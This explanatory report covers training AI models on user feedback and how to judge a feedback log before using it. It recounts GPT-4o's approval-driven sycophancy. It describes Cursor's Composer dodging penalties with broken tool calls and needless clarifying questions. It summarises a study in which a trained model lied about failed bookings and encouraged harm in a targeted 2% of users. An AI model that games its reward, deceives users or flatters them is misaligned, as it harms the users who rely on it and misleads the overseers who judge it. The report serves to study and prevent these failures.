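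Earlier user signals may explain some of the rest. In the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' choices between two answers, which ChatGPT requested millions of times a day. Some staff had warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe. If users prefer flattering answers, these comparisons will record that preference.

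### Why the A/B test missed the fault

In the earlier example of people asking about their plans, agreeing answers met the need 50% of the time and got a thumbs-up 82.5% of the time. For correcting answers, the figures were 70% and 62%. Suppose an update raises the share of agreeing answers from 30% to 70%:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up rate | 68.2% | 76.4% |
| Answers that meet the need | 64% | 56% |

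An A/B test scored on thumbs-ups would show a gain of about 8 points when the model had become 8 points worse, no matter how many users took part.

OpenAI also used its A/B test to choose between versions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company tested a handful of candidates, and employees said users preferred the winner's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. If five candidates are equally good and differ only in how much they please people, the most pleasing one will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that repeatedly keeping whichever version retains users is a form of optimisation, even without a reward model.

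Flattery can also raise the return rate, so the rate is not separate evidence. In research on emotional use of ChatGPT, OpenAI found that extended daily use was associated with worse outcomes for users. This does not show that heavy use caused harm, but a developer cannot assume that a higher return rate is a good sign.

After launch, users helped expose the fault by complaining publicly that ChatGPT was absurdly flattering. The A/B test could not have shown that flattery was the problem, because it reduced users' reactions to totals.

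### What has changed since

OpenAI began measuring sycophancy directly. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* lists test scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o and 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. OpenAI also counted sycophantic answers in the A/B test of GPT-5, so that test could detect what the April test, which measured a different outcome, had missed.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company also worked with more than 170 outside mental health experts on an October update, which cut responses that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. In *CoVal*, a prototype from January 2026, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) collected people's reasons for their preferences to show developers why a crowd had chosen an answer.

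User approval can still conflict with safety. When the data company Surge AI asked evaluators to compare the models blind, 48% preferred GPT-4o and 43% preferred GPT-5. A release test based on preference alone would have kept GPT-4o, the more sycophantic model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Tangermann reported in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* that OpenAI's chief executive called for "better use of user signals" two months later.

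OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, when 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it daily (Fortune, 2026). *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (Tech Times, 2026) described a June subpoena from 42 state attorneys general for records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention. In October eight states sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states cite sycophancy as evidence that the company worked to increase engagement and dependency. These allegations do not establish what caused the April fault.

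### Cursor's coding model

Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on live use and can release a new version every five hours. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from interactions with the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and tests it before release.

The speed matters because the training method estimates how a small change to the current policy would affect the reward, so it works best with answers from that policy. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data increase the risk of over-optimisation. In their A/B test, users kept more of the retrained model's edits and sent fewer dissatisfied messages, and the model responded 10.3% faster.

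An earlier Cursor product, Tab, provides a simple example of such a reward. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simplified reward of 0.75 when the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the programmer rejects it and 0 when Tab shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

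$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The policy therefore learns to show a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer to dismiss.

Tab can sensibly avoid a negative reward by showing nothing, but Composer's training accidentally let it do the same by making broken tool calls. Composer makes a tool call to read a file or run a command, and Cursor's engineers discarded records in which the call was invalid. In this kind of training, discarding a record has much the same effect as giving it a reward of zero. With Tab's reward values, attempting a task with a 10% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.15, so a broken call is better. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to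 fail.

Training can produce broken calls without any plan, although Jackson and colleagues describe them as deliberate. Penalties for failed attempts make attempts less likely and unpenalised responses more likely. The engineers fixed the fault by treating broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call is also penalised by 0.25, attempting the task has the higher expected reward whenever there is any chance of success.

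Composer's second trick was to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Part of its reward came from the code it edited, so asking a question let it avoid a penalty. This was harder to remove than the first trick because Cursor wants such questions when a request is ambiguous, so it couldn't simply penalise them all. Without a fix, Composer would have edited code much less often. The engineers noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward.

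This kind of avoidance can also make a measure of success look better. Suppose users make 60 easy requests and 40 hard ones, and keep 90% of the edits for easy requests and 50% of those for hard ones. If the model attempts every request, users keep 74 of 100 edits. If it responds to half of the hard requests with a question instead of an edit, they keep 64 of 80, or 80%. The retention rate rises by 6 percentage points, although users keep ten fewer edits. Cursor's reported gain in edits that persisted would be easier to interpret alongside the number of edits the model attempted.

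### Do real users expose a model's tricks?

Jackson and colleagues argue that a model has a harder time getting away with cheating in live training than in a simulation, where cheating simply earns a higher score. The programmers using the model in live training have real work to finish, so each attempt to cheat in effect produces a bug report.

Live use has an advantage over simulation. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that models can sometimes recognise a simulated environment and behave differently in it. Users' complaints about a GPT-4o update also support the case for live use, although they came only after OpenAI had released the update widely.

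Cursor's own examples support it less well. The broken tool calls probably annoyed programmers, but the engineers had discarded the records of those calls, so the annoyance could not lower the reward. Monitoring, rather than complaints, revealed that the model was asking too many clarifying questions.

Monitoring works in simulations too. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the model, while training on simulated tasks, began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments or to use only the terminal. The researchers watched for such habits and added rewards to discourage them. A later version, Composer 2.5, solved some artificial tasks by recovering deleted information from leftover files. Cursor found these shortcuts with monitoring tools, according to *Cursor's Composer 2.5 Brings Smarter, More Reliable AI Coding Agents*.

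Users can expose a trick only if they notice it in time and the developer records their reaction. Composer typically receives feedback within an hour. A programmer will probably reject code that crashes immediately, but may keep code with a security flaw that nobody finds for three months. The reward would then count the flawed edit as a success.

### An early warning from simulated users

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval could produce worse behaviour than flattery. The researchers used a small Llama 3 model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the model in rounds on its best- and worst-rated conversations until the ratings stopped rising.

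| Situation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Encouragement | To encourage the user |
| A booking tool fails out of the user's sight | No mention of the error | To lie that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
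| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The researchers found similar results with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

They then changed the first situation so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and to behave properly with the others. The average reward helps to explain why:

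$$0.98 \times \text{reward from other users} + 0.02 \times \text{reward from the 2\%}$$

If the conversation contains clues about which group a user belongs to, the policy can raise the second term without lowering the first. A smaller group provides less training data, but the best policy for that group stays the same.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the change, and when 2% of users were affected, the scores matched those of the original model. Adding safety data improved the test scores but did little to stop the behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also used another model to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder to detect.

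The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harm, so the experiments can't measure how many real users would do so. They argue that a small minority is enough. In the main version of the 2% experiment, the users' descriptions also suggested whether they were gullible, but the effect persisted without that hint. The GPT-4o update produced similar flattery, but the published accounts don't establish that the model targeted particular users.

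### Checks before release

An A/B test is more informative if it measures an outcome that isn't part of the reward. In the example of agreeing and correcting answers, experts who reviewed about 600 random answers from each version would have an 80% chance of detecting the fall in quality. By contrast, RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes a system that trains on whether programmers accept suggestions, then releases a new model if its acceptance rate is higher. Such a test can show whether training raised acceptance, but not whether acceptance was the right goal.

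Even an outcome separate from the reward becomes less useful if the developer keeps choosing the version that scores best on it. Cursor regularly updates its internal benchmark, CursorBench, which uses tasks from its engineers' own work. A developer can also reserve one set of expert-reviewed prompts for the final decision and replace it after several releases.

Averages can obscure harm to small groups. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe an OpenAI analysis that found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. A random A/B test with 10,000 people would include about seven of them. Developers therefore need extra tests of high-risk conversations, like those OpenAI built around cases where its models were not yet giving ideal responses. Testers should run them in the product itself, with memory switched on, because a model can use clues in stored notes to treat users differently.

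Some outcomes take longer to appear than the time between releases. A developer that releases a version every five hours would release about 34 in a week, so an outcome measured after seven days would come too late to stop any of them. The developer can instead keep a small, randomly chosen group of users on one version for a month and compare them with the group that receives every update. It could count later bug fixes and reversed edits for a coding model, or ask an assistant's users a week later whether the advice had proved sound. It could slow its releases if the two groups' outcomes diverged.

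Expert reviewers need the power to block a release even when the metrics look good, although they will sometimes be wrong. Suppose that 10 of 100 candidate versions have a serious fault, and that reviewers object to 7 of these and to 18 of the 90 sound ones. Only 28% of their objections would be correct, but ignoring them would mean releasing seven faulty models. A sensible rule is to delay the launch after an objection until someone has tested the specific concern. In April 2025, when reviewers said a model seemed "slightly off", OpenAI could have measured how often it was sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

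Finally, a developer can limit how much the log-based reward influences training. In the example with the candid and flattering answers, the candid one scores higher only while the thumbs signal has less than about 29% of the weight. A developer can't know the safe limit for a real system in advance, and it may be low, since even a weight of 0.1 on hearts increased farewells at Meta. A reward's influence also depends on how much its scores vary. If the log-based scores vary ten times as much as the primary scores, a weight of 0.1 gives them slightly more influence than a weight of 0.9 gives the primary reward. The developer should therefore put both on the same scale before setting the limit, and reject any version whose primary score falls by more than an agreed amount.

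The developer also needs a safe version to return to. OpenAI's rollback took about a day but restored a model that was also sycophantic, because the company didn't want to lose that model's gains in mathematics, science and coding. When a fault builds up over several rounds, the previous release may already contain it. A developer should keep an older version that has passed the full set of checks and measure how far later models drift from it.

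## A complete fitness assessment of one log

A developer that assesses its log before training is less likely to have to restore an old model afterwards. The following case shows how to assess a log. The assistant, its log and its figures are invented, except where the text names a source.

A chat assistant gives 10 million answers in a month, and its terms allow the developer to train on 7 million of them. Users pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 70,000 of these (1%), and 80% of the ratings are positive. The developer wants to know whether the ratings are good enough to find failures, compare model versions or serve as a reward.

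The mix of tasks roughly follows ChatGPT's. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, practical guidance made up 29% of ChatGPT messages in June 2025. Guidance, writing and seeking information together made up 77%, and programming made up 4.2%.

### The question and the limits

Before looking at the ratings, the developer writes down the target quantity r*, the probability that an answer would meet the need of a user who sends a given prompt. The user judges whether the answer met the need a day later for writing and conversation, and an expert judges it for facts, code and advice.

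The target trial extends the earlier writing-assistant trial to every request from adult users that month. The developer would again show one of two answers, chosen at random, and get a verdict on it the next day.

The developer also sets a limit for each use:

- *Finding failures:* at least half of the thumbs-downs must point to a real fault.
- *Comparing versions:* the ratings must favour the same version as replies from randomly chosen users.
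- *Serving as the reward:* in every major task, the ratings must put common kinds of answer in the same order as the verdicts that define the target quantity.

### Relevance

The assessor asks for 1,000 random rated records. All but four contain the exact answer, the model version and the earlier turns. But in 310 of them, the assistant used stored notes about the user that the log does not include, so a possible confounder is missing.

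The assessor also checks how soon users give ratings. Half arrive within 20 seconds and 95% within ten minutes, before most people could have acted on any advice. The ratings therefore reflect first impressions, which are only part of the target quantity.

All the records come from the two current model versions, so they are timely, but they may not stay that way. Nie and colleagues trained a reward model on annotators' comparisons up to September 2024. It picked the preferred answer in 72.5% of pairs from the September batch but only 57.2% of pairs from the October batch, although the annotation guidelines had hardly changed. The assessor judges the log relevant enough for finding failures but only partly relevant for the other uses. This judgement is set to expire at the next release.

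### Completeness

The assessor starts with the 3 million answers that the developer may not train on, which come from work accounts and from people who opted out. The terms allow the developer to count these answers by task. Coding makes up 12% of them but only 5% of the usable answers, so just over half of all coding answers (360,000 of 710,000) are missing from the training data. The assessment also can't cover people who use the assistant at work.

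The 70,000 ratings come from 21,000 people, and the busiest 210 of them gave 9,800 ratings, or 14%. The developer should cap the number of ratings per person. Nie and colleagues similarly cap each AI character at 3% of their sampled conversations.

To find out how other users feel, the developer picks 4,000 of the usable answers at random as the assistant gives them. It asks the user to rate each one, with the same two buttons. Half respond, and 1,280 of the 2,000 replies (64%) are positive. The margin of error is

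$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.64 \times 0.36}{2{,}000}} \approx 2.1 \text{ percentage points}$$

The same formula gives the log a margin of error of only 0.3 points, but its figure of 80% is 16 points higher. If the replies are representative, the log's 70,000 ratings estimate average approval about as accurately as nine randomly chosen ratings would.

The table compares the log with the replies. In each task, half of the users the developer asked replied. The last column gives the lowest and highest possible approval among everyone asked, depending on whether none or all of the users who didn't reply were satisfied.

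| Task | Share of usable answers | Ratings in the log | Positive in the log | Positive among replies | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 30% | 20,000 | 85% | 62% ± 4 | 31–81% |
| Information | 25% | 12,000 | 70% | 66% ± 4 | 33–83% |
| Writing | 25% | 14,000 | 75% | 68% ± 4 | 34–84% |
| Conversation and other | 15% | 18,000 | 95% | 60% ± 6 | 30–80% |
| Coding | 5% | 6,000 | 50% | 58% ± 10 | 29–79% |
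| All | 100% | 70,000 | 80% | 64% ± 2 | 32–82% |

In the log, conversation is 45 points ahead of coding. Among the replies, the two are only 2 points apart, well within the margin of error. As at Meta, a reward model could therefore predict many of the log's ratings just by recognising the task.

An obvious correction is to weight each task by its share of the answers instead of its share of the ratings. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, build on this method. If π_c is the share of answers that belong to task c, and p_c is the positive share of that task's ratings, the corrected figure is

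$$\sum_c \pi_c\, p_c = 78.5\%$$

Weighting by task removes only 1.5 of the 16 points, because it can't correct for satisfied users being more likely to leave a rating. Judging by the replies in this log, they are about 2.25 times as likely to do so as dissatisfied users.

Morandi and Viswanathan also tested models that allow for such differences, using simulated feedback on a public dataset. Without outside knowledge of response rates, the models missed the true average by 22 to 33 points. With rough knowledge of those rates, the error fell to between 4 and 13 points. They suggest a developer can get this knowledge from its own counts of thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, but those counts alone can't separate how satisfied users are from how readily they click.

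Their approach also assumes that dissatisfied users rate more often. They cite one product where 34% of the feedback was positive and the corrected estimate of quality was 83%. Applying the same assumption to this log would push the estimate above 80%, further from the evidence in the replies.

The silent half could still change the result, but the log's figure of 80% would be correct only if 96% of them were satisfied. For guidance and conversation, the log's figure is above the possible range even after allowing for sampling error, so the ratings overstate approval in those tasks whatever the silent users thought.

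The FDA recommends such calculations, called quantitative bias analysis, to show how errors in the data might affect a result. It also asks researchers to specify in advance which error measures they will use. If the assessor had decided beforehand that satisfaction among silent users was probably within 20 points of that among users who replied, overall approval would be between 54% and 74%. The assessor judges the log too incomplete to estimate approval, either overall or for most tasks.

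### Accuracy

The random requests show how users rate when asked, but not whether their ratings are right. To check the ratings, the assessor needs a reference standard. The FDA recommends testing a definition on a large, representative sample and hiding from reviewers which treatment each patient received. Likewise, the experts who set the standard here see neither the user's rating nor the model version.

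Two experts judge each answer, and a third settles disagreements. Nie and colleagues found that relying on one annotator can hide real differences. Training raised a reward model's accuracy from 66.8% to 70.9% when three annotators agreed on the better answer, but accuracy stayed at 59.0% when the test used one randomly chosen annotator's verdict.

The experts review the 600 guidance answers that users rated on request:

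| | Answers that endorse the user's plan | Answers that challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 400 | 200 |
| Users approved | 70% | 46% |
| Experts judged the advice sound | 55% | 70% |
| Users approved when the advice was sound | 82% | 57% |
| Users approved when it was unsound | 56% | 20% |

Users prefer the endorsing answers, but experts more often judge the challenging ones sound. Users approve of unsound endorsements about as often as sound challenges. Volunteer bias can't explain this because the developer chose which answers to ask about. However, users who didn't respond might have rated the answers differently.

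The two columns also involve different prompts. The assistant probably challenges weak plans more often, and people with weak plans may be harder to please. The table is therefore strong reason for caution, but not proof that users would prefer the worse of two answers to the same prompt. The assessor judges that the ratings have not met the limit for use as a reward.

They do meet the limit for finding failures. The experts read 200 random thumbs-downs from the log and find a real fault in 130, or 65%, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

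### Traceability

The assessor asks an engineer to trace 500 randomly chosen ratings back to the user's click, and 485 turn out to be attached to the answer the user rated. In nine cases, the user had rated a second attempt, but the log attached the rating to the first. In the other six, the record of the click is missing. If nine in 500 is typical of the whole log, about 1,260 of its 70,000 ratings are attached to the wrong answer, an error the developer can correct.

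The FDA also recommends recording when and why data holders changed how they collect data. The developer's records show that the app began displaying the rating buttons all the time halfway through the month, instead of only when the pointer was over an answer. The share of answers with a rating rose from 0.8% to 1.2%, and the positive share of ratings from 74% to 84%. Neither model version changed, so the new display is the most likely cause.

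The assessor judges the log traceable on two conditions. The developer must repair the misattached ratings and store the button design with each rating.

### Three verdicts

The log is fit for finding failures. If the experts' sample is typical, about 9,100 of the month's 14,000 thumbs-downs were given to answers with real faults. OpenAI similarly says that a thumbs-down in ChatGPT usually means something went wrong.

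However, the developer can't use the log to rule out a fault. Judging by the replies, only about one dissatisfied user in 180 presses thumbs-down. A fault in one answer in 100,000 would occur about 70 times in the usable data, but there is only a one-in-three chance that at least one of those answers would get a thumbs-down. To find rare and dangerous faults, the developer needs tests that try to provoke them. The verdict would change if a later review found real faults in fewer than half of the answers marked thumbs-down.

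*Comparing versions: unfit without random requests.* During the month, the developer assigned users at random to version A or version B:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive in the log (35,000 ratings each) | 78% | 82% |
| Positive among replies (1,000 each) | 65% | 63% |

B leads by 4 points in the log, but A leads by 2 points among the replies. The replies alone don't show that A is better, because the margin of error on their difference is about 4 points. However, the log and reply results differ by 6 points, which chance would not easily explain, so users probably volunteer ratings differently for the two versions.

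To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4 points, the developer needs about 2,300 replies per version, or 4,600 requests at the current response rate. It should also check that users of both versions respond equally often. If the ratings and the replies favoured the same version over several releases, the developer could use the ratings for a first screening.

These ratings are unfit to serve as the reward. Training on them would probably teach the policy to endorse users' plans, including bad ones. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not help.

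A small version of the target trial could change this verdict. The developer would write an endorsing and a challenging answer to each prompt, show one at random, record the user's rating and have experts judge the answer. If the 15-point gap in soundness is real, about 170 expert judgements of each kind of answer would give an 80% chance of detecting it. If the gap disappeared when the prompts were the same, the main objection would weaken, although users' ratings would also have to stop favouring endorsement. The developer would then have to test other common differences, such as those between long and short answers and between justified refusals and compliance.

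In the meantime, the ratings might have a more limited role. Nie and colleagues became more cautious after version 12 of Meta's character model. Their reward model scored version 12's answers higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on prompts from user traffic, but in only 43.7% on internal traffic. In the live test, a measure of engagement among active users was 2.9% lower.

They now try to keep that preference rate below 65%. They also keep models of user signals out of direct reinforcement learning, and use them only as an extra score for choosing which candidate answers the next model will imitate. Han and colleagues suggest optimising for hearts only where the helpfulness score is already high. These restrictions don't correct inaccurate ratings, but they give the policy less room to exploit them.

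### A form for assessing other logs

An assessor should complete one copy for each intended use, and fill in the first three rows before anyone looks at the ratings.

| Item | Evidence to request | Found | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | The decision that the data will support, and who will make it | | |
| Target | The outcome, who judges it and when; the eligible users; the answers to compare | | |
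| Limits | The results that would make the log unfit | | |
| Relevance: answers | Share of records with the exact answer, model version and settings | | |
| Relevance: outcome | Time from answer to reaction, and what users can't know by then | | |
| Relevance: other influences | Share of records that lack earlier turns, subscription tier, stored notes or interface details | | |
| Completeness: losses | Counts by task after permission, deletion, reaction and filtering | | |
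| Completeness: users | Number of people who reacted, and the share of reactions from the busiest 1% | | |
| Completeness: random requests | Number asked and number of replies; results by task with margins of error; the range if none or all of the silent users were satisfied | | |
| Accuracy | Blind expert verdicts for each kind of answer; approval rates for good and bad answers | | |
| Traceability | Share of sampled reactions that lead back to the right answer; dates of changes to models, buttons and filters | | |
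| Verdict | Fit, fit with conditions or unfit; the data that would change this; the event that triggers a new assessment | | |

### Three real datasets on the same criteria

The next table applies the criteria to Meta's hearts, the WildReward data and the thumbs ratings that OpenAI used in the April 2025 update of GPT-4o. The scores are based on what Han and colleagues, Peng and colleagues and OpenAI disclosed. "Not met" means their own accounts show a serious gap. "Undisclosed" means an outsider can't tell, because the company may have done the check without publishing it. "Unproven" means the published evidence is not enough to tell whether the data suit the use in question.

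| | Meta's hearts | WildReward data | ChatGPT's thumbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Partly met: includes earlier turns, but hearts cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing | Partly met: real conversations, but only in English and Chinese, and without images or outside tools | Undisclosed: who rated, and for which tasks |
| Accuracy | Not met: predicts hearts well, but separates factual from non-factual answers poorly | Partly met: small manual checks, but the labelling model could use its own opinion when a message was unclear | Undisclosed: no error rates, though OpenAI says ratings can favour agreeable answers |
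| Completeness | Not met: about 0.1% of messages have a heart, and a missing heart counts as a negative label | Not met: about 82% of sampled follow-ups gave no clear feedback, and users who wrote nothing more are absent | Undisclosed: number of ratings and share of answers rated |
| Traceability | Partly met: describes sampling and filtering, but not how to trace a label to its source | Met: code, data and labelling instructions are public | Undisclosed: filters and the weight of the reward |
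| Finding failures | Unfit: a missing heart does not indicate a fault | Fit with conditions: complaints often name the fault, but someone must check them | Fit with conditions: someone must check each case |
| Comparing versions | Unproven: predicts heart rates, not quality | Unproven: no test against live releases | Unproven: the A/B test did not reveal the sycophancy |
| Serving as the reward | Unfit as the main reward: training produced premature goodbyes | Unproven: improved benchmark scores, but no full reinforcement learning run or test with live users | Unproven: OpenAI thinks the ratings probably amplified sycophancy |
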